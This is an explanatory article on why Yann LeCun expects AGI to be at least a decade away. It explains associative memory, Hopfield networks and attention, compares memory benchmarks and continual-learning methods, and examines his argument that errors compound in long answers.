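# How long memory, reasoning and planning take to add to AI systems, and why forecasts of imminent AGI have failed

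## The claim that AGI is at least a decade away

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most kinds of cognitive work. Researchers have been predicting its arrival since the 1950s. Some people now say it has already arrived, others expect it within two or three years, and others think it needs inventions nobody has made yet.

One of the best-known sceptical answers came in March 2024 from Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta and a winner of the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Lex Fridman asked him why he kept saying that AGI was not coming soon. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun began by saying that AGI would not be an event. He expected gradual progress and went through what was still missing.

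Systems would have to learn from video how the world works, and he said that bringing this up to human performance would take "quite a while". They would need a large associative memory (the transcript prints "associated memory"), which is a store that returns a whole item when given part of it or something like it. He said many of the basic techniques for this existed, but getting them to work in a full system was a separate problem. Systems would also have to reason and plan, and all these abilities would have to work together. They would then need hierarchical planning, which means planning in large steps and then breaking each into smaller ones, and the ability to adapt to many different situations as the brain does. There would also be problems that nobody had run into yet. He expected all of this to take "at least a decade and probably much more". He said he had heard people claim for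 12 to 15 years that AGI was just around the corner, and that they had been "systematically wrong".

LeCun's decade covers the whole list, not memory or reasoning alone. It is also a minimum, so the earliest date that fits his answer is 2034. A few minutes earlier, he had given hardware as a separate reason for patience, estimating that it would take something like 100,000 to a million graphics processors to match one human brain. Yet he told Fridman that he saw a path to human-level intelligence and hoped to get there before he had to retire.

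### Memory, reasoning and planning in a house move

Someone organising a house move uses every ability on LeCun's list. They use memory when the removal firm offers a Tuesday in week six and they recall the landlord saying in week one that the lift is out of service on Tuesdays. Reasoning is drawing a conclusion from facts they already have. The van holds 20 cubic metres and the furniture fills 35, so they need two trips. Each trip takes three hours and the van is due back at four, so loading has to start by ten. Planning is choosing what to do, and in what order, by picturing the results, such as nobody being able to work in the last week if the internet is cancelled too early, or having to live on takeaways if the kitchen is packed first.

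The plan also has levels. "Pack, transport, unpack" breaks down into rooms, then boxes, then details such as how to tilt a sofa round a bend in the stairs. The abilities depend on one another. If the lift breaks, the plan has to change, the new plan needs new arithmetic, and somebody has to remember on the day which version is current.

### What a language model is

LeCun aimed his criticism at large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and its rivals. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, that takes in text and gives a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. Engineers train the model by comparing its prediction at each point in existing text with the token that really follows, then adjusting the values to make that token more likely. LeCun put the amount of training text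 at about ten trillion tokens, roughly everything public on the internet. To produce an answer, software picks a token using the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Companies turn this text predictor into an assistant by training it further on good answers and on tasks with checkable results. After that the values normally stay fixed, so what a user tells the assistant is held only in its context window, the text and other input the model can process at one time, unless other software saves it.

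LeCun told Fridman that systems of this kind either lacked four things or had them only in primitive form: an understanding of the physical world, persistent memory (information that a system keeps after a session ends), reasoning, and planning. He partly blamed the training data. A training set of ten trillion tokens is about 2 × 10¹³ bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 20 megabytes a second, so the child has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes, or fifty times as much.

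Fridman objected that language is already compressed, so a byte of text may hold far more than a byte of vision. LeCun's own remarks support this objection. He also said that a useful model of the world can leave out most of the detail in a scene, such as the texture of the carpet, and in that case the child learns nothing from many of those visual bytes. His figures have also changed. In February 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*, he put public text at about 10¹⁴ bytes and called that roughly equal to what a child sees in four years, which removes the earlier fifty-fold gap. The byte comparison therefore does little to prove his broader point that people learn about sofas and staircases mainly by handling them, though that point doesn't depend on it.

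### Two separate arguments

LeCun's list of missing parts is what forecasters call an inside view, a forecast made from the details of the problem. His remark about 12 to 15 years of wrong announcements is an outside view, a forecast made from how similar cases turned out. He gave them together, but either could be wrong even if the other is right.

The inside view could be wrong. Engineers might use ordinary software to give a language model a good enough memory, or more training might produce the reasoning, and a list that looked like ten years of work would shrink within two years. Even then, the past announcements of imminent AGI would still have been wrong, and they would give some reason to doubt the next one, since it might overlook a missing part that nobody has listed.

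The outside view might fail. Perhaps the people who announced AGI in 2012 were a few enthusiasts who would have announced it in any year, or perhaps they had a fraction of the computing power that laboratories have now. Their mistakes would then be weak evidence about a forecast made today. But the evidence from missing abilities, such as a system's inability to remember last week's conversation, does not depend on those earlier forecasts.

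The outside view doesn't give a number either. A dozen years of failed forecasts is a reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year, but it doesn't help in choosing between ten years and thirty. The estimate of a decade has to come from the inside-view list, and it depends heavily on the list's vaguest item, the problems nobody has met yet. Nobody can examine those problems in advance. The reason to expect them is that earlier projects ran into problems of this kind, which is itself outside-view evidence.

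### How the definition moves the date

LeCun dislikes the term AGI. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, sorts existing definitions by whether a system must already do the tasks or only be able to learn them, and by which tasks count. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, defines AGI as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work". The researcher François Chollet measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start.

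A system that could handle all the desk work of a house move, and of most office jobs, but could not lift a box would be close to AGI by Hassabis's definition. Whether it met OpenAI's definition would depend on how much of the world's valuable work is physical, and the date might have to wait for robots that can build, drive and nurse. Chollet's measure would give little weight to the skills the system already had. If it needed a million examples to learn a trade that an apprentice learns in a year, it would score badly on that measure in the same year that it passed Hassabis's test.

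Goldfeder and colleagues reject nearly all of these definitions because, they argue, people are not general. Humans are good at what they evolved to do and poor at much else. Even Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best chess player in history, loses to an ordinary computer program. Hassabis and Elon Musk have replied that the brain is general in the way a computer is, able to learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) adds that "human-level" has no fixed meaning, because people differ so much in ability, schooling and tools.

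A forecast date still needs a definition of what is being forecast. The paper's replacement for AGI, "superhuman adaptable intelligence", is AI that can learn to exceed people at anything important they do, and in that respect it sets a higher bar than most versions of AGI. LeCun still talks about "human-level" AI, and his tests for it are driving a car and loading a dishwasher. His "at least a decade" therefore refers to AI that can also handle the physical world, and is probably later than a date for cognitive work alone would be.

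### How LeCun restated the claim in 2026

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to start AMI Labs, a Paris company that builds world models, which are learned models that predict how an action will change a situation. The Observer reported that the company raised $1.03 billion in its first funding round. LeCun now stands to lose money as well as reputation if his claim is wrong, as do the heads of the laboratories he criticises if theirs are wrong.

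In February 2026, at a summit in India, Yann LeCun said that AGI was still years away and that language models were a dead end. He wanted systems that understand the real world, have persistent memory, and can reason and plan, which is nearly the same list as in 2024. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that on 1 April he said that "at the very best" researchers might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path, but would not yet have reached human intelligence. His reason was that for 70 years AI had always turned out to be harder than people thought. By his estimate, human-level AI will not arrive before 2031. This is consistent with 2034, but he gave no arrival date.

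LeCun's remark at the VivaTech conference in Paris on 17 June was weaker still. "It's not going to happen next year," he said. His next sentence in the Observer's account shows that "it" meant a "country of geniuses in a data center", a phrase that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, used for large numbers of AIs that outdo human experts. Taken literally, the remark rules out only 2027. LeCun also allowed that building better language models could be one path, though "kind of a slow way". *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that three weeks later he was again saying that language models would not get to real intelligence.

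LeCun's view of what language models can do has shifted more than his view of when AGI will arrive. In 2024 he said that they "can't really reason". By February 2026 he called them strong in code, mathematics and law, where language supports the reasoning. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026, in Korean) reports that he said in Seoul on 12 October that current AI mostly replays what people already know, except in mathematics and software. He now argues mostly from AI's limits in the physical world. He had already used the dishwasher example in 2024, so he did not invent a new test when the old one became awkward. But he has partly conceded reasoning, one of the four abilities he had said were missing.

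### The case that AGI is near or already here

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude, its language model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians ran several proof-checkers on it and found every step valid.

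Two days later Musk declared on X that "super intelligence has arrived", as worded in El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). Superintelligence usually means AI far beyond human ability, a higher bar than AGI. LeCun replied that there were still no cars that could drive themselves in all conditions, a skill that most 17-year-olds learn in 20 hours (quoted in full in NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'*, 2026). Other users answered that 17-year-olds have 17 years of training before they learn to drive, and that driverless cars were already carrying passengers.

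Musk gave no definition, and his post named no model. Still, the proof is hard to reconcile with LeCun's 2024 statement that language models cannot really reason. It is weaker evidence about the rest of his list, since a computer can check a proof line by line but can check very little of a house move. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, expects the methods to carry over to anything that can be tested, including the improvement of AI itself. If he is right about that, work on the other missing parts would speed up too. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a post in which Yudkowsky also says that a week earlier forecasters expected the Riemann hypothesis to be resolved in 2035. That forecast was about nine years too late, while LeCun's outside view includes only forecasts that came too early.

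Musk is not the only one to say that AGI has arrived. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that it already had. Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that superintelligence could be a year to 18 months away. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, gives no date in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, but he sees "very rapid progress towards machines that are intelligent" and thinks some people are in denial about it.

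Hassabis has moved his forecast closer several times. In December 2025 he said AGI could be five to ten years away, and in May 2026 he spoke of 2030 or possibly sooner. *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (Tom's Guide, 2026) reports that he settled on 2028 or 2029 later that year, and attributes part of his confidence to progress with agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. He has admitted that some of his urgency is meant to make governments pay attention, which is a reason to discount his tone a little.

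His account of what is missing is close to LeCun's. In April he listed memory, learning from new experience, and consistent reasoning, which still breaks down on simple problems. He considers all three necessary for AGI. He expects this work to take two or three years, while LeCun said at least ten. Some of that difference comes from how AGI is defined, because "cognitive tasks" exclude physical ones such as loading a dishwasher. The rest comes from disagreement about how long each part takes to build.

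## Associative memory and learning after training

LeCun told Fridman that many of the basic techniques for a large associative memory already existed. The best known, the Hopfield network, dates from 1982, and nearly every current language model contains a close relative of it, the attention mechanism. The models lack a way to keep what they have taken in once a conversation ends, which is a separate problem with only partial solutions so far.

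### How a Hopfield network completes a pattern

A program retrieves an item from ordinary computer memory by the number of its location, and can't retrieve it without that number. An associative memory needs only a piece of the item. Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, gave the example of a reference to a physics article by Kramers and Wannier. An ideal memory would return the whole reference from the fragment "& Wannier, (1941)", even if "Wannier" were misspelled as "Vannier".

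John Hopfield, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, built his memory out of simple units that are either on or off. In the notation of Yampolskaya and Mehta (2025), in *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology*, an "on" unit has the value 1 and an "off" unit has the value −1. Every unit has a connection to every other unit, and the strengths of these connections hold the memories. In a network of N units, the weight between unit i and unit j is

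wᵢⱼ = (1/N) Σ pᵢpⱼ

The sum runs over all stored patterns p, and no unit connects to itself. Each pattern raises the weight between two units if they have the same value in that pattern and lowers it if they differ.

To recall something, a user sets the units to a damaged or incomplete copy of a pattern. The network then updates one unit at a time, in random order. The unit's new value is the sign of the total signal from the other units, each multiplied by its weight:

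new sᵢ = sign(Σ wᵢⱼsⱼ)

Hopfield explained why this settles down by giving every state of the network an energy:

E = −½ Σ wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ

Whenever a unit changes its value under this rule, the energy falls. The network therefore can't return to an earlier state, and it stops when no single change would lower the energy further. The stored patterns lie at low points of the energy, so a network that starts from a damaged pattern can recover the original as its energy falls.

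A network of four units is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose it stores the single pattern (1, −1, 1, −1). The weight between units 1 and 3 is then +¼, as is the weight between units 2 and 4, and the other four weights are −¼. Now start the network from (1, 1, 1, −1), which has the second value wrong. The signal reaching unit 2 is

(−¼)(1) + (−¼)(1) + (¼)(−1) = −¾

The total is negative, so unit 2 switches to −1. That one update restores the pattern and lowers the energy from 0 to −1.5. In the starting state, units 1, 3 and 4 receive signals of +¼, +¼ and −¼, which have the same signs as their current values, so the result is the same whichever unit is updated first. If two of the four values are wrong, chance determines whether the network ends up in the original pattern or its mirror image (−1, 1, −1, 1), which is also stable and equally close to the start.

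Larger networks hold several patterns in the same weights, and the patterns interfere. Yampolskaya and Mehta show that when a network of N units sits in one of P random patterns, each unit receives its correct value plus noise of typical size √(P/N). With few patterns, the noise is too weak to flip a unit's sign. Hopfield simulated a network of 100 units and found that five random patterns were almost always stable. With fifteen, about half the patterns drifted to a stable state with fewer than five errors, and the rest ended in quite different states. He put the limit at about 0.15N patterns. Researchers later settled on about 0.138N if small errors are allowed, so 1,000 units can hold roughly 138 patterns.

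Hopfield found that storing patterns past the limit makes all the memories irretrievable, not just the latest, unless the network has some way of forgetting. He fixed this by capping each weight at a small maximum, so that new patterns gradually erase old ones and only recent memories remain. The same choice between gradual forgetting and losing everything arises in methods for teaching language models new things.

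### Attention as recall

Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, described a version whose patterns can be lists of any numbers. Write the stored patterns as the columns of a matrix X. The update is

new state = X softmax(βXᵀ·state)

The calculation runs from right to left. Multiplying Xᵀ by the state gives one similarity score for each stored pattern. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, with most of the weight going to the highest score. The positive number β sets how strongly the top score dominates. Multiplying X by these weights gives a weighted average of the stored patterns.

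Suppose the memory holds the patterns (1, −1, 1, −1) and (−1, 1, 1, 1), and the state is again (1, 1, 1, −1). The similarity scores are 2 and 0. With β = 1, the softmax weights are 0.88 and 0.12, and the new state is about (0.76, −0.76, 1, −0.76). All four signs match the first pattern, but the second pattern has made three of the values smaller. With β = 3, the new state is about (0.995, −0.995, 1, −0.995), which is nearly perfect recall in one step.

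Ramsauer and colleagues proved that one update is typically enough to retrieve a pattern that is well separated from the others. They also proved that the number of random patterns the memory can hold grows exponentially with the patterns' length, whereas in Hopfield's original network it grows only in proportion to length. But when several stored patterns resemble each other, the update can return a blend of them.

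They also pointed out that this update has the form of attention, the central operation in the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models. In attention, the model multiplies the numbers representing each token by learned matrices to get three lists: a query, a key and a value. It compares each query with the keys and returns a weighted average of the values:

output = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

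Here the queries Q are the state, the keys K are the stored patterns, and β is 1/√d, where d is the length of a key. According to *Sparse and Structured Hopfield Networks* (2024), the match is exact only when each layer has a single attention operation and its matrices leave the numbers unchanged. A real transformer still retrieves by similarity, but it runs many attention operations side by side, compares one learned version of a token and returns another, and goes through each layer once instead of repeating the update until the state settles.

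In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun himself calls transformers "stacks of associative memory modules" based on self-attention. So a model with the records of a whole house move in its context can connect the removal firm's offer of a Tuesday with the landlord's remark about the lift, even if the two are fifty pages apart. But the stored patterns are the tokens of the current conversation, and they disappear when it ends. The memory therefore still needs to persist, and it needs to be bigger, since LeCun asked for a *large* one. Engineers can work on this with a longer context window, notes that software searches on demand, or changes to the model's weights.

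### Keeping everything in the context window

The simplest approach is to keep the entire history as text and give it to the model every time. The software doesn't have to summarise or discard anything, because the model uses attention to read the whole history. Context windows have grown quickly enough to make this practical for many purposes. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 with a standard window of 8,192 tokens, and less than a year later Google announced a version of Gemini that could take a million tokens.

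Putting the whole history in a model's context is hard to beat when the history is short. LoCoMo, an older test of memory for long conversations, has an average history of only about 16,000 tokens. In a comparison reproduced in *EnSIMem* (2026), a model with the whole history in its context scored 82.5%, while one that had to search for relevant passages scored 63.3%. Mem0, a memory program for AI agents, scored 65.3%, and the best specialised system scored 86.3%.

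The obvious limit is computation. Standard attention compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a history roughly quadruples the comparisons. Histories can also exceed the model's context window. *DeferMem* (2026) describes the larger edition of the LongMemEval test, in which each question comes with about 500 conversations totaling 1.5 million tokens. Some tests for AI agents now exceed 100 million tokens.

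A long context also makes mistakes more likely well before it is full. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu and colleagues, 2023) reported that models used information better when it was near the beginning or end of a long input than in the middle. In *LongMemEval-V2* (2026), Wu, Ji and colleagues saw a related problem in newer models. They gave GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, only the records that contained the answers to a set of questions, and it got 65.3% right. When they cut the records down to the relevant passages and added short notes, it got 86.3%. Part of the difference was because some full records didn't fit in the context window.

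### Notes and searchable records

Software can also keep information outside the model. It saves old conversations, or facts and summaries drawn from them, in a database or ordinary files. When a question comes in, the software finds the entries that seem relevant and copies them into the context window. A common method gives each passage a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. The software then finds the passages whose lists best match the question's. Attention also compares items by similarity, but here the comparison covers a store that can be as large as a disk.

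The search may miss relevant information. Chanhnourack (2026), in *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation*, traced one such failure in tests of his own memory product. The answer to the question "How many different doctors did I visit?" was spread over three of 45 conversations. A basic search picked ten conversations but none of these three, and the model gave a normal-sounding reply that there was no record of any doctor's visits. A wider search found all three, but the model then had to work out that two mentions of Dr Patel meant one person and that a colonoscopy the user was only considering didn't count as a visit.

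More processing doesn't always help. Chanhnourack tried a checking step that corrected three wrong answers but made 11 of 58 correct ones wrong, and he dropped it.

What a system saves matters as much as how it searches. A summary might say that the lift is out of service on Tuesdays but leave out a later message that a mechanic has repaired it. *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (2026) compared a range of designs and found none that was best for every kind of task. Summaries worked well for finding a detail in a long, coherent conversation, but a system had to keep the full record to handle a series of database changes, where the order of the steps determines the result.

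Deployed assistants mostly rely on saved notes and search. OpenAI began testing saved memories in ChatGPT in February 2024, a month before LeCun's interview, and in April 2025 it let ChatGPT also draw on a user's earlier conversations. Google and Anthropic added similar features to Gemini and Claude later in 2025. Programming assistants such as Claude Code also read files of standing instructions when a session starts. In all of these products, other software supplies text to a model whose weights stay the same. LeCun's statement that language models "don't really have persistent memory" is still true of the models themselves, but users of the finished products would notice the lack of memory much less than in early 2024.

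### What memory tests measure

The doctor question comes from the standard edition of LongMemEval, which has 500 questions, each with its own history of about 40 to 60 dated conversations. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) gives the length of a history as about 115,000 tokens. Some questions need a single fact, while others require combining several conversations, calculating with dates, or finding the latest version of a fact that has changed. Thirty have no answer in the history, and the right response is to say so. A language model marks the answers against a key.

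The best scores reported in 2026 are above 95%, though they are less comparable than they look.

| System | Reported result on LongMemEval | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos, using Claude Opus 4.6 | 478 of 500 (95.6%) | May use a different edition of the data from its rivals |
| Archivist, tested by Chanhnourack | 479 and 475 of 500 in two runs | The developer tuned the system on the same 500 questions |
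| Agent Zero Memory | 95.60% | Chanhnourack found no statement of the edition or the marking model |
| Mastra | 468 of 500 (93.6%) | The better-known figure of 94.87% averages the question categories |
| StateMem, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 65.6% | The model ran with its written reasoning switched off |

Chanhnourack also lists a claimed score of 481, but that system received only the conversations that contained the answers, about two per question, so it hardly had to search. When he had one set of answers marked a second time, three verdicts changed, so a lead of one or two questions means very little.

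It is also unclear how far these scores measure memory. Chanhnourack gave the same retrieved conversations to several models, and the number of correct answers ranged from 93 to 479. The setups also differed in tools and extra context, so the models alone don't explain the gap. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026), by contrast, concludes that the store matters more than the model, because eight models using its store all scored between 92.2% and 95.6%. That result may only mean that all eight could read the stored material well enough.

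*Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026), the source of the StateMem figure, found that the same DeepSeek model scored 66.6% with the entire history in its context and no memory system. *Memanto* (2026) cites recent analyses concluding that, as context windows grow, scores depend more on a model's reasoning than on the design of its memory. Chanhnourack's figures mostly support this. With the same reader, basic search gave 454 correct answers out of 500, and his full system gave 474, only 20 more.

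*Beyond Recall* (2026) points out that every target answer in LongMemEval is a fact stated in the conversation history. Even a perfect score would therefore show only that a system can find and combine what was said. A system could rank near the top without any model of how a particular user reasons, which is what *Beyond Recall* tests.

Among newer tests, BEAM extends conversations to 10 million tokens. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) tests whether a system avoids relying on outdated memories, such as an old moving date. *When Does Memory Help?* introduces MERIT, which scores whether an assistant's actions leave a simulated world in the right state, regardless of what the assistant says. For the house move, it would check whether the van is booked for a day when the lift works.

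*MemDev-Bench* (2026) applies memory to programming, using the histories of real software projects. In a comparison on 150 tasks, the causal-memory system completed 52.7% and Hybrid Memory Search completed 47.3%, a difference of eight tasks. Both had access to relevant history, and both failed about half the tasks. These figures don't measure how much the memory contributed, since a coding agent can complete some tasks without any.

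LongMemEval-V2 comes closest to testing what a new employee learns on the job. Wu and colleagues recorded AI agents using an online shop, its administration pages, a discussion forum and ServiceNow, a program companies use to manage office requests. They then wrote 451 questions about things an experienced colleague would know: where a page keeps a certain button, what happens after a particular click, how to complete a routine task, which mistakes recur, and when a question rests on a false assumption. The smaller version has a history of about 25 million tokens, and the larger one about 115 million. General knowledge isn't much help, since the best model they tried got only 14.1% of the answerable questions right without the history.

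Each memory system takes in the recordings one at a time and then returns up to 200,000 tokens of evidence for a question. A fixed small model, Qwen3.5-9B, writes the answer. Simple search scored 42.8% on the smaller version and 38.1% on the larger one. The best complete system, AgentRunbook-C, scored 74.9% and 70.1%. It saves each recording as a file, and a coding agent searches the files using written instructions, a list of contents and a search script.

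That is a big improvement over simple search, but the agent took about two minutes to gather evidence for each question, while simple search took a fraction of a second. The agent was also weakest on questions about recurring mistakes. In the smaller version, its evidence led to correct answers on only 48.3% of these questions, compared with 58.6% for OpenAI's Codex, an ordinary coding agent without the extra instructions and script.

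### Changing the weights

People can ride a bicycle without looking up how. A neural network can retain what it learns in a similar way by changing its weights, so that the learning affects everything it does later without taking up space in the context. The standard way to change the weights is further training, which engineers call fine-tuning when it follows the main training. This works for the new material, but it can destroy what the network learned earlier.

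A model with only two weights can show why. Suppose it multiplies each of two inputs by a weight and adds the results. Both weights are 1, so the input (1, 1) correctly gives 2. Engineers then train it on a new fact, that (1, 0) should give 3. Only the first weight affects this answer, so training raises it from 1 to 3. The model now gets the new fact right, but (1, 1) gives 4. Training on both facts would have produced weights of 3 and −1, which fit both, but training on the new fact alone leaves the second weight at 1.

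Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen reported in 1989 that a neural network that had learned to add one quickly lost that ability when they trained it to add two. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Many of a language model's billions of weights contribute to several abilities at once, so a week of training on one company's procedures can damage its French or its arithmetic.

A long-standing remedy is to mix old examples in with the new ones. AI companies can do this because they have their original training data, but it is expensive and hard to repeat every evening for each of several hundred million users. Many researchers in continual learning, which means learning from new experience without losing old knowledge, are now looking for cheaper ways to protect that knowledge.

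One of them limits which weights can change. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model in which a large table of memory slots replaces one of the ordinary layers. Each slot has a key and a value, both learned in training. For every token, the layer finds the few keys that best match a query and returns a weighted average of their values, which is again the recall step of a modern Hopfield network. When new text arrives, the method compares how often that text activates each slot with how often ordinary text does. It then changes only the slots that the new text activates unusually often and leaves the rest of the model unchanged, which is like giving the new fact its own weight in the two-weight example.

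Lin and colleagues taught the model new facts and then tested it on other general-knowledge questions. After ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model, its score on those questions fell by 89%. After LoRA, a popular method that trains a small set of added weights, it fell by 71%. With the sparse method it fell by only 11%, though the model learned the new facts equally well. Even so, a system that learns every day would go through hundreds of such rounds, and the losses might build up. The experiment also dealt only with facts, which a database can store well, so it gives little evidence about whether a model could learn a trade this way.

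Titans, a design from Google researchers, changes some weights while the model is reading. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, added a small neural network M to a transformer as its long-term memory. For each piece of input the model computes a key k and a value v, and M should return v when given k. The error is

ℓ = ‖M(k) − v‖²

A surprising input produces a steep gradient ∇ℓ, which shows how the error depends on the memory's weights, and M changes more in response. The full rule, with t counting the steps through the text, is

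Sₜ = ηSₜ₋₁ − θ∇ℓ

Mₜ = (1 − α)Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

S carries over some of the surprise from recent input, because the sentences after a surprising remark are often worth remembering too. η controls how long this lasts, θ how large each change is, and α how much old content is erased from the memory. During its main training, the model learns to set all three according to the input. To read from the memory, the model passes a query through M without changing M.

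If M is a single matrix and starts at zero, the first update adds a multiple of vkᵀ. Hopfield's weight rule adds the same kind of product, with the pattern as both key and value. His capped weights also made room for new memories at the expense of old ones, much as α does. So Titans still forgets, but it gives the model some control over what it loses.

Behrouz and colleagues reported that Titans could find facts in texts of more than two million tokens. Their models were small, with at most 760 million weights, and they tested them mainly on single long texts. Someone could save M at the end of a session and load it the next day, but success on a long document doesn't prove that the memory would still be useful after a year of varied work.

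Several of the same researchers extended the idea in *Nested Learning* (2025). Their model, Hope, has a series of memory blocks. The fastest update often, and slower ones update only after much more input. The fast blocks can store this afternoon's instructions while the slow ones keep what has held true for longer, and if a fast block loses something, a slower one may still have it. Hope was also a small model, with about a billion weights, so its results don't show how the method would behave in a system the size of ChatGPT.

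### Whether notes are enough

An engineer might object that notes make all of this unnecessary. A fact mentioned once can be saved as a note and used immediately, without damaging the model's other abilities. The user can also read, correct or delete the note, which is hard to do with a fact stored in billions of weights. The LongMemEval scores suggest that the problem is close to solved for personal facts. Notes can also hold methods. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) described an agent that played the video game Minecraft by writing short programs. The agent saved the programs that worked and reused them later, including in new game worlds and as parts of more complicated programs. It could do more and more in the game, although the underlying model never changed.

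Voyager is strong evidence for the objection, because it shows that a system can gain skills and keep them outside its weights. For this to work, a person or model has to be able to write the skill down as text or code, and the game has to have commands that carry it out. A lot of office work can be handled this way, but written instructions aren't enough for tilting a sofa round a bend in the stairs. A newcomer could memorise pages of advice from an experienced mover and still scrape the wall.

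The reply to the objection is that a system which relies on notes never really gets better at anything. It looks up what to do each time, with the same ability it started with. The results of Wu and colleagues give this some support. In one experiment they skipped the search and gave a coding agent exactly the recordings that held the answers. It correctly answered 98.6% of the questions about fixed details, such as what appears on a page, but only 51.7% of those about recurring mistakes.

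That figure isn't enough to support the argument by itself. The agent ran on GPT-5.4-mini, and a stronger model might have drawn the lessons. Wu and colleagues also didn't train a model on the same recordings, so their experiment doesn't show whether changing the weights would have worked any better.

AI companies can also get skills into the weights without solving continual learning, by collecting examples of successful work and training the next version of a model on them. The current model doesn't learn, but its replacement has the skill when it arrives some months later. That may be good enough for something as common as programming. It works less well for one small firm's unusual software, because a company training a model for everybody has little reason to include examples of that work and may have no right to see them.

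Notes could cover a large share of the cognitive work in Hassabis's version of AGI. LeCun's version also requires physical skills, which notes convey poorly, so it depends much more on systems that can change their weights without forgetting. Researchers have been working on that problem since at least 1989.

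## Reasoning in steps

In 2024, LeCun told Fridman that language models "can't really reason". He argued that they do little computation before they answer and that mistakes build up in long answers. Both arguments can be checked with arithmetic and depend on how the model is used.

### Fixed computation and accumulating errors

A language model sends every token through the same stack of layers, so it does about the same amount of computation for each one. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, LeCun pointed out that the computation behind an answer therefore depends only on the size of the network and the number of tokens in the answer, not on whether the question is easy, hard or impossible. People, by contrast, spend longer on harder problems.

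A model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per weight for each token. If a model with 100 billion weights answers with the single token "ten", it performs about 200 billion operations, whether the question was what number comes after nine or what time to start loading the removal van.

His argument about mistakes starts with e, the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. If every token carries the same risk and nothing later repairs the damage, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

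(1 − e)ⁿ

If each token has a 1% chance of error (e = 0.01), the chance that an answer is correct is 37% at 100 tokens and 0.004% at 1,000. LeCun had been making this argument since 2023. In posts copied on a Japanese notes page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, he wrote that training can make e smaller but can't eliminate the problem. He thought the solution was a model that doesn't produce its text one token at a time. He admitted to Fridman, though, that treating the errors as independent was "a very strong assumption".

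Some evidence supported his view. In its main training, a model continues text that somebody else wrote, but in use it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) measured the effect of this mismatch and concluded that errors do accumulate in generated text.

### What happens when errors can be repaired

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions its assumptions that errors are independent, permanent and occur at a constant rate. Dropping the assumption that errors are permanent changes the result most.

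Suppose the model immediately catches and corrects nine errors out of ten. The rate of lasting errors falls from 0.01 to 0.001, and the chance of a correct answer at 1,000 tokens rises to 37%. Correction only postpones the decline, because at 10,000 tokens the chance is again about 0.004%.

Miranda also describes a model in which no error is permanent. At each step, an answer that is on track goes wrong with probability e, and an answer that has gone wrong gets back on track with probability r. Over a long answer, the chance of being on track settles where the two flows balance:

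P = r / (e + r)

With e = 0.01 and r = 0.1, P is 91%, and it stays there however long the answer gets.

| Assumption about errors (e = 0.01) | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never repaired | 37% | 0.004% | practically zero |
| Nine in ten repaired at once, the rest never | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| Each can still be repaired later (r = 0.1) | 91% | 91% | 91% |

The last row gives the chance that the answer is on track at that point, which is the relevant measure when only the conclusion matters. In the online discussion *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, the writer Gwern similarly argued that a model working through a problem in writing can reach a wrong result, then detect and correct the error, so the probability of error can fall as the text gets longer.

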